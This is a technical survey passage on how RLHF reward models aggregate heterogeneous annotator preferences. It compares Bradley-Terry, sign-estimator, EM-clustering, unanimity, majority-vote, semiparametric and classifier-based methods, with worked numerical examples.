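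Adding rewards together also requires a common scale. If a developer trains one reward model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, both with the 0-1 loss, the sum of their scores depends on two arbitrary scales, so the developer has to decide how much helpfulness is worth a given amount of harmlessness. Bradley-Terry scores share a unit, the noise in annotators' choices, although heterogeneity distorts that unit.

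### When order or direction is enough for the policy

The last step of RLHF turns scores into a policy, the language model's probability for each response. With a KL penalty, the exact solution weights each response's starting probability by $e^{r(y)/\kappa}$.

In the linear model, developers only need to know the direction. If the estimated scores are $c$ times the true mean utilities for some positive number $c$, multiplying $\kappa$ by $c$ gives the same policy as the true utilities would have. Developers have to choose $\kappa$ anyway, so they can try the same range of policies as someone who knew the scale, but they have no guidance about which value of $\kappa$ to start from.

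Without the linear model, the developer knows only the order of the responses by mean utility, which is enough if there is no KL penalty. The policy then puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, the one with the highest mean utility. Farias adds that the estimator recovers the NLHF solution. Under symmetry, the response with the highest mean utility wins a majority of labels against every rival, so it is a Condorcet winner, which NLHF also chooses when there is no penalty.

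With a penalty, scores that put the responses in the correct order can still give the wrong policy. Suppose the mean utilities of three responses are 2, 1 and 0, the starting model gives them equal probability, and $\kappa$ is 1. The correct policy gives them 67%, 24% and 9%. Scores of 2, 1.9 and 0 have the same order but give 49%, 44% and 7%. No other $\kappa$ would fix this, because restoring the odds between the first two responses would require lowering $\kappa$ to 0.1, which would make the third response almost impossible.

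Even the order of the policy's probabilities can change. If the starting model is twice as likely to produce B as A, a true utility difference of 1 in favour of A makes A the more likely response at $\kappa=1$, but an estimated difference of 0.1 leaves B more likely. Aouad and colleagues show that the two policies rank responses the same way if the starting model gives higher probability to responses with higher mean utility. Developers can't rely on this condition, since they use RLHF partly to correct the starting model's ranking.

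The scale can also vary between prompts. Annotators compare responses to the same prompt, so multiplying all the score differences for one prompt by ten would not change the 0-1 loss. A single $\kappa$ would then let the language model drift much further on that prompt than on the others. A linear reward model with fixed features prevents this by using the same weights for every prompt. When developers train the whole network, the features can change too, and the theory guarantees only the order.

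### A small group with strong views

Everything so far depends on the symmetry assumption. Real populations won't satisfy it exactly, so it matters how quickly the estimator gets worse as they deviate from it.

In the detail-and-warmth example, a mild violation of the symmetry assumption causes little error in the sign estimator. If 60% of annotators have the vector $(2,-1)$ and 40% have $(0,1)$, instead of half each, the mean is $(1.2,-0.2)$. With independent normal features of variance 1, the sign estimator's direction is about 2 degrees off and the Bradley-Terry estimator's is about 9. The assumption is sufficient but not necessary, because the sign estimator still gets the order right whenever the majority agrees with mean utility on every pair.

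A small group with strong views is a harder test. Suppose the features are detail and irreverent humour. For 90% of annotators, the utility vector is $(1, 0.5)$, so they like detail and mildly enjoy the humour. The other 10% like detail just as much but find the humour deeply offensive, with a vector of $(1,-9.5)$. The mean is $(1,-0.5)$, so a developer who wanted to maximise mean utility would avoid irreverent humour.

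With the same normally distributed features, the sign estimator converges to a direction of about $(1, 0.32)$. This direction rewards irreverence, as the majority does, and its angular error is 44 degrees, so it picks the wrong winner on about 24% of pairs. The Bradley-Terry estimator gives about $(1, 0.28)$, with a slightly smaller error of 42 degrees. Both errors are too large to be acceptable.

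As with the blunt answer, stronger objections from the minority hardly change the result. If the minority's weight on irreverence were −95 instead of −9.5, the mean weight would fall from −0.5 to about −9, but the sign estimator's direction would move by less than a quarter of a degree. In their lay summary, Aouad and colleagues criticize the standard method for giving strong preferences too little influence, but their sign estimator doesn't measure strength either. It relies on symmetry to make the majority agree with the mean.

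Kim and colleagues warn more generally that preference learning often favours widely held opinions and can produce policies biased towards some groups. Symmetry is least plausible for questions where a response is slightly convenient or amusing for most people but seriously harmful or offensive to a few. Developers care a good deal about such questions when they train a model to be harmless. Symmetry is more plausible for matters of taste, such as length or tone, where preferences may be spread fairly evenly around the average.

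A developer with a linear reward model can check for some violations of symmetry without knowing who supplied each label. Under symmetry, making a feature difference larger or smaller never changes which response the majority prefers, because the mean utility difference keeps its sign. In the irreverence example, the more irreverent of two responses wins 56.0% of labels when they differ by a full unit of irreverence and nothing else, but only 48.5% when they differ by 0.2 units. If the linear model is right, a reversal like this shows that the population isn't symmetric. Detecting it could take many labels, since it takes about 4,700 to put a share of 48.5% two standard errors below one half.

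If the check fails, changing the loss again won't help much, because the sign estimator already uses the majority's choice on each pair, and the size of each majority depends on how much people disagree. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* concludes that targeting the average reward across user types requires more information about the annotators, and that even a minimal amount can improve results substantially. The simplest such information is a record of which labels came from the same person.

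## Pooling annotators or modelling them separately

A developer who knows which labels came from the same person does not have to treat the population as a single annotator. Full pooling fits one reward model to all the labels regardless of who gave them, as the Bradley-Terry and sign estimators do. No pooling fits a separate model to each annotator and then averages their utility vectors. Partial pooling sorts annotators into groups, fits one model to each group, and averages the groups' vectors, weighted by group size.

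The separate models can use the ordinary Bradley-Terry fit, which is correct when all the annotators behind the labels have the same tastes, and the average of the models then doesn't depend on the symmetry assumption. In the example with irreverent humour, 90% of annotators had the utility vector $(1, 0.5)$ and 10% had $(1, -9.5)$, and both single-model estimators were more than 40 degrees off. A developer who fitted the two groups separately with enough labels would recover both vectors, and their average, weighted by group size, is the true mean, $(1, -0.5)$.

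Sometimes the groups are known in advance. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* takes a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, and estimates separate utilities for Republicans, Democrats and people who named neither party. The weighted average of these utilities is highest for "not at all likely", the Republicans' first choice. The Borda count, which determines the ranking in a Bradley-Terry fit, is highest for a different answer, although each group ranks that answer only second or third. Varying how often each option appeared in comparisons changed the Borda ranking for 306 of 1,519 questions from 19 such surveys, whereas the average utility doesn't depend on those frequencies.

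### Spending a fixed number of labels

Suppose half of all annotators are like Ana, who values a response 3 higher than its rival, and half are like Ben, who values it 2 lower. The true mean difference is 0.5. If the developer knows which annotators belong to which half and collects $n$ labels, split equally, the usual large-sample formulas give these results:

| Method | Estimate with unlimited labels | Standard error |
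|---|---|---|
| Full pooling | 0.14 | $2.0/\sqrt{n}$ |
| One model per group, then an average | 0.50 | $4.0/\sqrt{n}$ |

Fitting the groups separately removes the bias but doubles the standard error. Annotators like Ana choose the first response 95% of the time, and at such a lopsided share, a small error in the share causes a large error in the estimated utility difference. A share of 93% implies a difference of 2.6, while 97% implies 3.5. Full pooling has lower mean squared error below roughly 90 labels, and separate models have lower error above that.

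No pooling has a further problem when each person supplies only a few labels. One might expect the errors in thousands of individual models to cancel in the average. Random errors do, but a logistic fit to a handful of labels is also biased, and adding more people doesn't reduce that bias. Someone like Ana will choose the first response five times out of five 78% of the time, and the best-fitting utility difference is then infinite. A common remedy is to add half a label to each side before taking the log-odds. With that adjustment and an unlimited number of annotators, the average of the individual estimates for this pair is:

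| Labels per person | Average of individual estimates |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 0.42 |
| Unlimited | 0.50 |

With five labels each, modelling the annotators separately does barely better than the 0.14 from full pooling. The adjustment pulls Ana's estimate toward zero from 3 to 2.1 on average, but Ben's only from −2 to −1.7, so Ana, the more decisive annotator, again loses more influence.

Real reward models have far more weights to estimate. In the main simulation by Aouad and colleagues, 4,000 sampled users label five pairs each. Fitting 2,880 weights to five labels requires a strong penalty on large weights, but such a penalty defeats the purpose of separate models. It makes each person's fitted vector roughly proportional to the sum, over their pairs, of the chosen response's features minus the rejected response's. The average of those vectors is then roughly proportional to the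 same sum over everyone's pairs. If the features are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, this average points in the same direction as the pooled Bradley-Terry estimate.

### Finding the groups with EM

Partial pooling is a compromise, since a group can supply enough labels to fit a model even if its members can't do so individually. If the developer doesn't know the groups, an expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm can estimate them along with their utility vectors. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, proposed a version for RLHF, which Aouad and colleagues adapted to estimate mean utility. The developer chooses a number of groups $K$ and a starting vector for each, and then repeats two steps:

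1. Assign each annotator to the group whose current vector makes all of that annotator's labels most probable.
2. Refit each group's vector by Bradley-Terry, using only the labels of the annotators now in it.

The first step puts annotator $i$ in the group

$$k(i) = \arg\max_k \sum_j \log\sigma\big(s_{ij}\,\langle x_{ij},\hat\beta_k\rangle\big)$$

where $x_{ij}$ is the feature difference in the annotator's $j$-th pair and $s_{ij}$ is +1 if they chose the first response and −1 if they chose the second. Aouad and colleagues start from random vectors scattered around the pooled Bradley-Terry estimate and stop when nobody changes group. If group $k$ has $N_k$ of the $N$ annotators, the estimate of the mean utility vector is

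$$\hat\beta = \sum_{k=1}^K \frac{N_k}{N}\,\hat\beta_k$$

This is full pooling when $K=1$ and no pooling when each annotator is a separate group. The paper's text weights groups by size in this way, but its pseudocode returns the plain average of the $K$ vectors. Implementations should follow the text. In the irreverent humour example, a plain average would give $(1,-4.5)$ instead of $(1,-0.5)$, because 10% of annotators would get half of the influence.

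Chakraborty and colleagues designed the algorithm to protect minorities, and their experiments show how full pooling can affect a minority group. They used GPT-4 to simulate annotators from two groups with different preferences, then trained a single reward model on various mixtures of the two groups' data.

| Majority to minority | Accuracy on majority's labels | Accuracy on minority's labels |
|---|---|---|
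| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Most of the loss in accuracy on the minority's preferences has already occurred when the majority outnumbers the minority 2:1. Accuracy below 50% means that the model more often than not picks the response the minority rejected. EM correctly sorted all 60 simulated annotators, 30 from each group, by the fourth iteration. But this was an easy test, because GPT-4 simulated the annotators using two deliberately different sets of instructions, and the algorithm was given the right number of groups.

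They then trained the language model to maximise the expected reward of whichever group fared worst. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* argues against combining rewards this way, because pairwise choices determine each group's rewards only up to an arbitrary added constant. The paper proves that, under weak conditions, only a weighted sum of the groups' rewards (plus a constant) gives a ranking that doesn't depend on these arbitrary constants. Weighting every person equally then gives mean utility.

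### How EM goes wrong

EM can assign annotators to the correct groups only if their labels distinguish the groups. Aouad and colleagues report that two of their simulated personas differ by 10 percentage points on average in their probability of choosing a given response. Suppose one group chooses the first response 55% of the time on every pair and another chooses it 45% of the time. Even if the algorithm knew both groups' preferences exactly, it would correctly assign an annotator with five labels only 59% of the time, and one with 100 labels about 84% of the time. Wrong assignments mix the groups and bring back the bias of full pooling. With one label per annotator, the groups can't be identified, as shown earlier.

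The algorithm can also find groups that don't exist. Take a population in which everyone values response A exactly 1 higher than B, and each person labels that pair five times. Full pooling would recover the difference of 1. With $K=2$, the algorithm separates people who happened to choose A often from people who happened to choose it less often. It then refits each group to labels that it selected for being extreme, and so mistakes noise for heterogeneity. Depending on where it starts, it can stop at several different divisions:

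| People in the first group | First group's difference | Second group's difference | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose A at least three times | 1.28 | −0.55 | 1.06 |
| Chose A at least four times | 1.90 | 0.11 | 1.18 |
| Chose A all five times | Infinite | 0.66 | Infinite |

Each division is a local optimum, meaning that neither step of EM would change it. The usual precaution is to run EM from many starting points and keep the solution with the highest likelihood, but here that would select the third division, which is the worst estimate. A penalty on large scores would keep the estimate finite, but the groups would still not correspond to real groups of annotators.

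The standard form of EM reduces this problem by giving each annotator a probability of belonging to each group. An annotator with three A labels out of five would then count partly towards both groups. Chakraborty and colleagues use hard assignment, which is simpler but places an annotator entirely in one group even when the probability of belonging to it is only 51%.

Choosing $K$ is difficult because setting it too low or too high causes bias. If there are too few groups, people in the same group still have different tastes, and the Bradley-Terry fit gives too little weight to the decisive ones. Adding too many groups leaves fewer labels in each and makes the algorithm more likely to sort people by noise. In the simulation by Aouad and colleagues, two groups improved on full pooling, but three or five did worse than two. They suggest that the smaller groups increased the variance or that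 the algorithm stopped at a poor local optimum. A developer can compare values of $K$ by holding out a few labels from each annotator and checking how well the model for that annotator's group predicts them, though this leaves fewer labels for fitting when they are already scarce.

### What two labels per person can correct

A developer may be able to reduce the bias without identifying groups of annotators. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* does this for DPO, using a dataset in which each person has labelled at least two pairs. The method estimates how much people disagree about each pair and adjusts the predicted choice share accordingly.

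Let $\Delta$ be the mean utility difference on a pair and $V$ the variance of that difference across people. Expanding the logistic curve around $\Delta$ and averaging over people gives

$$p \approx \sigma(\Delta) + \tfrac12\,\sigma''(\Delta)\,V$$

The first-order term in the expansion disappears because deviations from the mean average to zero. Standard DPO uses only $\sigma(\Delta)$. When $\Delta$ is positive, $\sigma''$ is negative, so the second-order term moves the predicted share towards 50%, as heterogeneity does to real shares.

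To estimate $V$, the method first trains a model on two labels by the same person, which predicts the probability that one person would choose the first response in both pairs. The developer then enters the same pair twice. Call the result $q$. It is the average of people's squared choice probabilities, so $q - p^2$ is the variance of those probabilities, and dividing by the squared slope of the logistic curve converts it to units of utility:

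$$V \approx \frac{q-p^2}{\sigma'(\Delta)^2}$$

No one has to label the same pair twice, but the model has to extrapolate from two different pairs to two identical ones.

For Ana and Ben's pair, $q$ is 46.1% and $p$ is 53.6%, which gives an estimated variance $V$ of 3.1 at the true difference of 0.5. At that difference, the uncorrected curve predicts a share of 62.2%, while the corrected curve predicts 53.2%, close to the real 53.6%, but only because two errors happen to cancel. The estimate of $V$ is well below the true variance of 6.25 because choice probabilities near 0 or 1 hardly change as preferences get stronger. The expansion is also inaccurate when people disagree this much, so using the true variance would lower the predicted share too far, to 44.3%.

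The paper tests the method on an artificial problem with 40 possible responses arranged in a circle and three equally common types of user. The average reward is highest near the favourites of the two outer types, but standard DPO favoured responses in the middle. The correction moved the language model towards the outer responses, and making it stronger than the theory prescribes brought the result closer to the optimum. The method improves on DPO but is not a consistent estimator.

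### A label from every type

If every user type labels every pair, a developer can estimate mean utility consistently by using only the unanimous pairs, as described earlier for Ana and Ben. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* proves that, with more than three types, any consistent loss must ignore every pair on which the types disagree. The theorem assumes that the types are equally common, that choices are logistic, and that the loss depends on the responses in each pair only through their probabilities under the language model and the starting model.

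The proof uses populations in which some types are almost certain to choose A and others are almost certain to choose B, with utilities that cancel out. Votes are then almost never unanimous, so a loss that used the disagreements would have to yield the mean from them alone. When one remaining type is undecided, consistency fixes how the loss must change with that type's vote, but when two are undecided, the same rules give the wrong answer unless the loss doesn't depend on these votes.

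Consistency and sample efficiency therefore conflict when a developer trains the language model directly on the labels. The two-label correction uses all the data but isn't consistent, while the unanimity loss is consistent but leaves most of the data unused when people often disagree. A developer can instead average separate reward models for each type, as suggested earlier, relabel the dataset with the average, and run DPO on the new labels. The theorem doesn't apply to this method, which is consistent and uses all the labels if the developer can learn each type's rewards. However, it requires training and storing a model for each type.

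The paper also tests the unanimity loss by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B on conversations from HH-RLHF, with new labels from three simulated annotator types, who prefer long, short and medium-length text respectively. Agreement with the true average reward rose from 89.6% to 93.9% for reward models and from 67.4% to 71.7% for DPO. But the comparison doesn't account for the number of labels needed. For each pair, the researchers drew new labels from all three types until all three agreed. On Ana and Ben's pair, that procedure would take 13 labels on average to produce one usable label.

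### Majority labels

Another way to combine several labels on a pair is to take a majority vote, which doesn't require annotator identities. This is a separate decision from pooling annotators, because it changes the labels that go into the fit rather than the number of models. If a share $p$ of individual labels favours A, the majority of $m$ independent labels (with $m$ odd) favours A with probability

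$$p_m = \sum_{k>m/2}\binom{m}{k}p^k(1-p)^{m-k}$$

With $p = 60\%$ and five labels, this is 68%. The majority of five still favours the less popular response 32% of the time.

As $m$ grows, $p_m$ approaches 1 on every pair where $p$ is above one half and 0 where it is below. Under the symmetry assumption, Aouad and colleagues show that $p$ is above one half exactly when A has higher mean utility. In the linear model, the majority label for a feature difference $X$ therefore approaches $Z = \mathrm{sign}\langle X,\bar\beta\rangle$. A Bradley-Terry fit to these labels minimises

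$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log\big(1+e^{-c\,Z\langle X,\theta\rangle}\big)\big]$$

where $\theta$ is the direction of the weight vector and $c$ is its length. If $\theta$ points along $\bar\beta$, then $Z\langle X,\theta\rangle$ is positive on every pair, and the loss falls towards zero as $c$ increases. Any other direction gets some pairs wrong, and each of those costs at least $\log 2$ however large $c$ is. With sufficiently varied pairs, only the direction of mean utility can bring the loss to zero, and this is also the sign estimator's target.

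Under symmetry, a linear model can reproduce the majority's choices, though not the individual choice shares. A convex loss is therefore no longer a problem once $m$ is large.

Unfortunately, $m$ has to be very large. The table below gives the errors with unlimited pairs, calculated numerically for the population with vectors $(2,-1)$ and $(0,1)$ and independent normal features of variance 1. The last column shows how many pairs a budget of 20,000 labels would cover.

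| Labels per pair | Angular error | Pairs covered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13° | 20,000 |
| 5 | 11° | 4,000 |
| 25 | 7° | 800 |

Progress is slow because of the close pairs, where the population is almost evenly split and even 25 people often produce the wrong majority. Voting also discards information. On a nearly even pair, a majority vote of five is worth only about 3.5 individual labels, although it takes five to produce. With five labels on five different pairs, the developer would also learn about five different feature differences. Repeated labels are a poor way to reach this target because the sign estimator has the same target and needs only one label per pair.

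Repeated labels are more useful in a test set, where a developer may want to know which response the majority prefers in each pair. They should come from different people. If Ana and Ben each labelled their pair many times and the developer took each person's majority, each response would get one vote, and the labels would no longer show that the first has the higher mean utility. Scores fitted to majority labels predict how a panel would vote, rather than the share of individuals who prefer a response.

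### Where disagreement comes from

Whether separate models are worthwhile depends on why annotators disagree. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorts the causes of disagreement in human-labelled preference datasets into ten categories. It finds that most disagreements come from factors such as underspecified tasks and response style, which contradicts the common assumption that disagreement is noise.

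These two causes call for different remedies. A preference for short answers or bullet points may well stay the same across many prompts, so a model of each annotator or group can learn it. But if a prompt is underspecified, such as a request for "a good book about Rome", one annotator may assume the user wants a novel and another a history, even though both might agree on the best response to either request. Separate models would record this difference in interpretation as one in taste. A clearer prompt, or a response that asks what the user meant, would help more.

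Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, question whether many labels express preferences. They draw on sixty years of behavioural research showing that people answer questions they have no opinion on, form preferences on the spot from the context, and interpret the same question differently. They place annotators' responses on a spectrum from "non-attitudes", which contain no signal, to genuine preferences. In two RLHF datasets, removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts, and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale.

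Ghafouri and colleagues report that the inconsistency leans in a particular direction. Removing inconsistent annotators changed the average rating much more than it would have if they had answered at random around the same average as everybody else. This is a problem for every method in this section. A larger panel wouldn't cancel errors that most of its members share, and a model fitted to an annotator who tends to click "harmful" when unsure would include that habit in the annotator's estimated values. Random clicking would be less of a problem for separate models, since a person who answers at random has an estimated utility vector near zero and hardly affects the direction of the average.

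Removing inconsistent annotators is also risky, because some may contradict themselves out of indifference rather than carelessness. They find both responses about equally good, and mean utility should include that indifference. If such people are more common in some groups than others, filtering them out changes whose preferences the reward model represents. The 18.6% figure shows that whether to filter matters, but not that the filtered verdicts are closer to what the population wants.

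The two papers are compatible, because Zhang and colleagues studied why different people disagree, while Ghafouri and colleagues studied how reliably annotators answer. An annotator can consistently prefer short answers but have no settled view about which of two insults is worse. A developer could therefore find that modelling annotators separately is useful for style but adds little on contested questions of harm. Asking the same annotators a small share of the questions on each topic again would show where their answers are stable enough to model.

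## Estimators that do not assume a logistic choice curve

Modelling annotators separately still relies on the logistic curve, because each model is a Bradley-Terry fit. Another remedy for misspecification is to keep one reward model for everybody but not assume a logistic curve. A developer can estimate the curve from the labels, train a model that only has to rank responses correctly, or count wins.

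### Fitting the curve along with the policy

Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, assumes only that the link function is some increasing curve $F$, the same for every pair. The method trains the language model directly on the labels, as DPO does, and the reward stays implicit in the resulting policy. With a KL penalty of weight $\kappa$, the best policy $\pi^*$ multiplies each response's starting probability by $e^{r/\kappa}$. Rearranging this gives the reward difference in terms of the policy:

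$$r(A)-r(B)=\kappa\,t_{\pi^*}(A,B),\qquad t_\pi(A,B)=\log\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}-\log\frac{\pi(B)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}$$

The number $t$ is the change in the log-odds of A over B since the start of training. If training triples those odds, $t$ is $\ln 3$, or 1.10.

The share of labels that favour A is then $F(\kappa t)$. Because $F$ is unknown, $\kappa$ cannot be separated from it, so Kallus treats the combination as one unknown increasing curve $G(t)$. Econometricians call this a single-index model because one number per pair, $t$, determines the choice share. DPO is the special case in which $G$ is logistic.

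The most direct way to fit the model is to try every curve for every policy. Let $t_i$ be the policy's value for pair $i$, and let $z_i$ be 1 if the annotator chose the first response and 0 otherwise. The estimate is

$$\hat\pi=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\max_{G\text{ increasing}}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big[z_i\log G(t_i)+(1-z_i)\log(1-G(t_i))\big]$$

The inner step, which statisticians call profiling, finds the best-fitting increasing curve for each candidate policy. This curve is easy to find by sorting the pairs by $t$ and averaging neighbouring values wherever the labels decrease. For example, five pairs might have $t$ values of −2, −1, 0.5, 1 and 3, and labels of 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1. The second and third labels are out of order, so the fitted shares are 0, ½, ½, 1 and 1.

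This example also shows why the profiled version is hard to train. Every policy that puts the five pairs in the same order gets the same likelihood, while one that swaps the second and third pairs fits perfectly. The objective changes only in jumps, and between them its gradient is zero. In practice, Kallus alternates between fitting the curve and taking some gradient steps on the policy with the curve held fixed.

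Two other versions avoid the jumps. One replaces the best increasing curve with a smooth regression of the labels on $t$. An error in that regression has only a second-order effect on the policy. A curve that slopes down fits the reversed scores equally well, so this version can't distinguish a policy from its exact opposite, and the developer has to check afterwards that higher $t$ goes with more wins. The other version compares labelled pairs with each other. If all pairs share an increasing curve, those where annotators chose the first response should tend to have higher $t$ than those where they chose the second. Kallus turns this into a loss that resembles DPO's. If $s_i$ is the value of $t$ for the chosen response over the rejected one in pair $i$, DPO minimises the average of $\log(1+e^{-s_i})$, and the ranking version minimises the average of $\log(1+e^{-(s_i+s_j)})$ over all combinations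 of two labelled pairs.

### What a shared curve reveals

Multiplying every $t$ by ten and stretching the curve to match leaves the predicted shares unchanged, so the labels don't determine the scale of the scores. Kallus therefore has the developer decide in advance how far the language model may drift from its starting point. After training, the developer rescales $t$ until the average KL divergence from the starting model on a set of prompts reaches that limit.

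The spacing of the scores can be recovered without knowing the shape of the shared choice curve, whereas the sign estimator needs a linear model to recover it. If A beats B in 70% of labels and B beats C in 70%, a shared curve of any shape implies that the two gaps are equal, so B's score is halfway between those of A and C. With enough varied responses, such comparisons determine the size of every gap relative to the others. Kallus proves this from the fact that the gap from A to C is the gap from A to B plus the gap from B to C, and only a linear rescaling preserves such sums. The spacing matters when there is a KL penalty, because scores in the right order but with the wrong gaps can produce the wrong policy.

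Under these conditions, the profiled version converges to the best policy within the drift budget as the number of labels grows, though Kallus gives no convergence rate. The theorem also requires that the policy set include that best policy, that the labelled pairs cover the responses the starting model produces, and that the developer find the exact maximum, which the alternating procedure may not do. The ranking version's guarantee applies to a step-shaped loss, but Kallus trains with a logistic loss.

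### Tests with an altered curve

Kallus tests the methods on simulated labels. In the main simulation, the labels follow the curve

$$\tfrac12\,\sigma\big(4(u-s)\big)+\tfrac12\,\sigma\big(4(u+s)\big)$$

where $u$ is the true reward difference and $s$ controls the departure from the logistic shape. At $s=0$ the curve is logistic. At $s=1.5$ it is nearly flat in the middle: a response that is better by 0.5 wins 51% of labels, and one that is better by 2 wins 94%.

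Kallus trained a small neural network on 1,000 labelled pairs to choose among ten actions, and repeated the run 1,000 times for each setting. All the methods did well at $s=0$. As $s$ rose, the rewards of DPO and the ranking version fell, though the ranking version still did well at small values of $s$. The regression version did best throughout. The profiled version's reward was lower but stayed roughly level.

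A second experiment used the language model Qwen3-0.6B, with another model's scores as the true reward. For each of 5,000 prompts, Kallus generated two responses and simulated a label. The curve had the same form without the factors of 4, because Kallus rescaled the reward differences to a standard deviation of 1. DPO again got worse as the curve departed from the logistic shape, and the alternatives were again more robust. Their order changed, however, with the ranking version the steadiest and the profiled and regression versions unstable. Kallus mixed 5% of the logistic curve into both fitted curves to keep their gradients usable. With four repetitions and 64 evaluation prompts, the result is suggestive at best, and Kallus advises reading it qualitatively.

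The experiments test whether the methods work with an unusual choice curve, but they do not show how well the methods work when annotators disagree more about some pairs than others. The altered curve matches what a developer would see if, on every pair, half of all annotators valued the first response $s$ more than average, relative to the second, and half valued it $s$ less. Lasting tastes can't produce this pattern, because a person's deviation on A against C is the sum of their deviations on A against B and on B against C, and two deviations of size $s$ add up to a deviation of size zero or $2s$, not $s$.

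### One curve cannot describe divided annotators

Aouad and colleagues note that normally distributed utility vectors are the standard way to model varied tastes in economics. As shown earlier, the choice share in such a population depends on both the mean utility difference and how much annotators disagree about the pair. A single-index model uses only one number per pair, so it cannot represent the two separately.

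In the earlier example, everybody gives detail a weight of 1, while weights on warmth have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 5. One extra unit of detail raises mean utility by 1 and wins 73% of labels, while three extra units of warmth raise it by 3 but win only 58%. Any increasing curve applied to mean utility would predict a larger share for the extra warmth. An estimator that fits an unknown increasing curve can therefore match both shares only by giving warmth too little weight, much as the Bradley-Terry estimator does.

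The same conflict arises without features, in the earlier population where half of all annotators value A, B and C at 5, 1 and 0 and the other half at −2, 1 and 0. A narrowly beats B, and B beats C in 73.1% of labels, but A beats C in only 55.6%. If one curve applied to every pair, A would score higher than B and so would beat C at least as often as B does. Fang and colleagues call this property strong stochastic transitivity. They report that statistical tests for it exist, so a developer can check whether any shared curve could fit. Here the check would need many labels, because the conflict depends on A's narrow lead over B, and it takes about 4,600 labels on that pair to put A's share two standard errors above 50%.

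Estimating the curve instead of assuming it is logistic may barely reduce the bias. In the population with utility vectors $(2,-1)$ and $(0,1)$ and independent normal features of variance 1, the Bradley-Terry estimate of the direction is off by 13 degrees even with unlimited labels. Fitting the best increasing curve along with the direction still leaves an error of about 12 degrees, by numerical calculation, whereas the sign estimator has none. Most of the error comes from fitting one curve to pairs with different amounts of disagreement, and only a small part comes from the logistic shape.

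Estimating an unknown choice curve accounts for differences between annotators when they differ only in how strongly they feel. Each annotator's utility vector is then a positive multiple of the same vector, so their utility difference on any pair is a fixed positive multiple of the mean difference, and averaging over annotators gives one increasing curve for all pairs. A single curve also works if every pair is equally divisive.

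Kallus contrasts methods that assume a shared choice curve with maximum score estimation, and hence with the sign estimator, by what each assumes about the random noise added to the score difference when a choice is made. A shared curve requires the noise to have the same distribution for every pair, while maximum score estimation requires only that its median be zero. Under this weaker assumption, the method can establish only which response in a pair should win.

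| Method | What it requires of the choice shares | What unlimited labels reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | One logistic curve for all pairs | Score differences |
| Unknown curve | One increasing curve for all pairs | Score differences, up to a common scale |
| Sign estimator | A majority for the response with higher mean utility | Order, or direction in a linear model |

### Training a classifier on single responses

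A developer who needs only the ranking of responses may not need the paired loss either. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) calls a reward model order-consistent if it ranks any two responses the same way as the true utility. Such a model is a strictly increasing function of the true utility, so it picks the same winner from a batch of candidates as the true utility would, even if its scores imply the wrong choice shares.

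Sun and colleagues assume that annotators choose the better response with a probability that starts at one half and rises with the utility gap. Most labels for a pair then favour the better response, so scores that match the majority on every pair are order-consistent. They also prove a bound for imperfect models, but it is of little use for human data. It guarantees the right order on even half of all pairs only if the model matches at least 98.4% of the labels. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so no scoring function could match more than about 84% of such labels.

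Their alternative to Bradley-Terry splits each comparison in two. The chosen response becomes an example of a winner and the rejected response an example of a loser, and an ordinary classifier learns to tell winners from losers one response at a time. With $f$ for the classifier's score before its conversion into a probability, the loss for one label changes from

$$-\log\sigma\big(f(y_c)-f(y_r)\big)\quad\text{to}\quad-\log\sigma\big(f(y_c)\big)-\log\big(1-\sigma(f(y_r))\big)$$

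The developer then uses $f$ as the reward. The classifier processes one response at a time, so it can be any standard method, including decision trees.

With unlimited labels and a flexible enough classifier, $\sigma(f(y))$ converges to the fraction of comparisons involving response $y$ that $y$ wins. If all responses to a prompt face each other equally often, that fraction is the Borda count. The classifier therefore has the same weakness as the Bradley-Terry fit when annotators disagree. In the earlier 60/40 example, the Borda counts are 60% for A, 70% for B and 20% for C, so the classifier's scores are 0.41, 0.85 and −1.39. B again ranks first, although the majority prefers A.

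### The classifier experiments

Sun and colleagues compared the two losses in more than 12,000 training runs. They used three open language models (Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B), each with and without supervised fine-tuning, and prompts from the helpfulness and harmlessness halves of HH-RLHF. They labelled the pairs with an existing reward model, whose scores they treated as the true rewards, and simulated labelling mistakes that were more common on pairs with similar scores. The reward models under test were a neural network trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, and a neural network and a set of decision trees trained with the classification loss. All of them took fixed numerical summaries of each response as input. To evaluate each reward model, they generated 500 responses per test prompt, used the model to pick one, and measured the true reward of that response.

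The classifiers generally picked better responses than Bradley-Terry. In runs with label error rates from 5% to 38%, Bradley-Terry did better below 10%, but its performance fell faster as errors became more common. With noise held at a moderate level, the classifiers did better at every dataset size from 5,000 to 40,000 labels. If all the disagreement among InstructGPT's contractors were noise, each would have an error rate of about 16%, within the range where the classifiers did well.

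These results are good evidence about noise, because both losses were applied to the same labels and one of the classifiers was a neural network like the Bradley-Terry model. The experiments did not test heterogeneity, since one reward model supplied every preference. They also picked the best of 500 responses, which depends only on the order of the scores. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty also depends on the gaps between scores, and the experiments did not test whether the classifier estimates those gaps accurately.

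### Comparing responses to different prompts

A classifier that takes one response at a time doesn't need the two responses in a comparison to answer the same prompt, and a Bradley-Terry model with features doesn't strictly need this either. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, a longer version of the same paper, argues that comparisons across prompts can yield more accurate labels because responses to different prompts tend to differ more in quality. Two responses from one language model to the same prompt are often about equally good, so annotators make many mistakes when comparing them.

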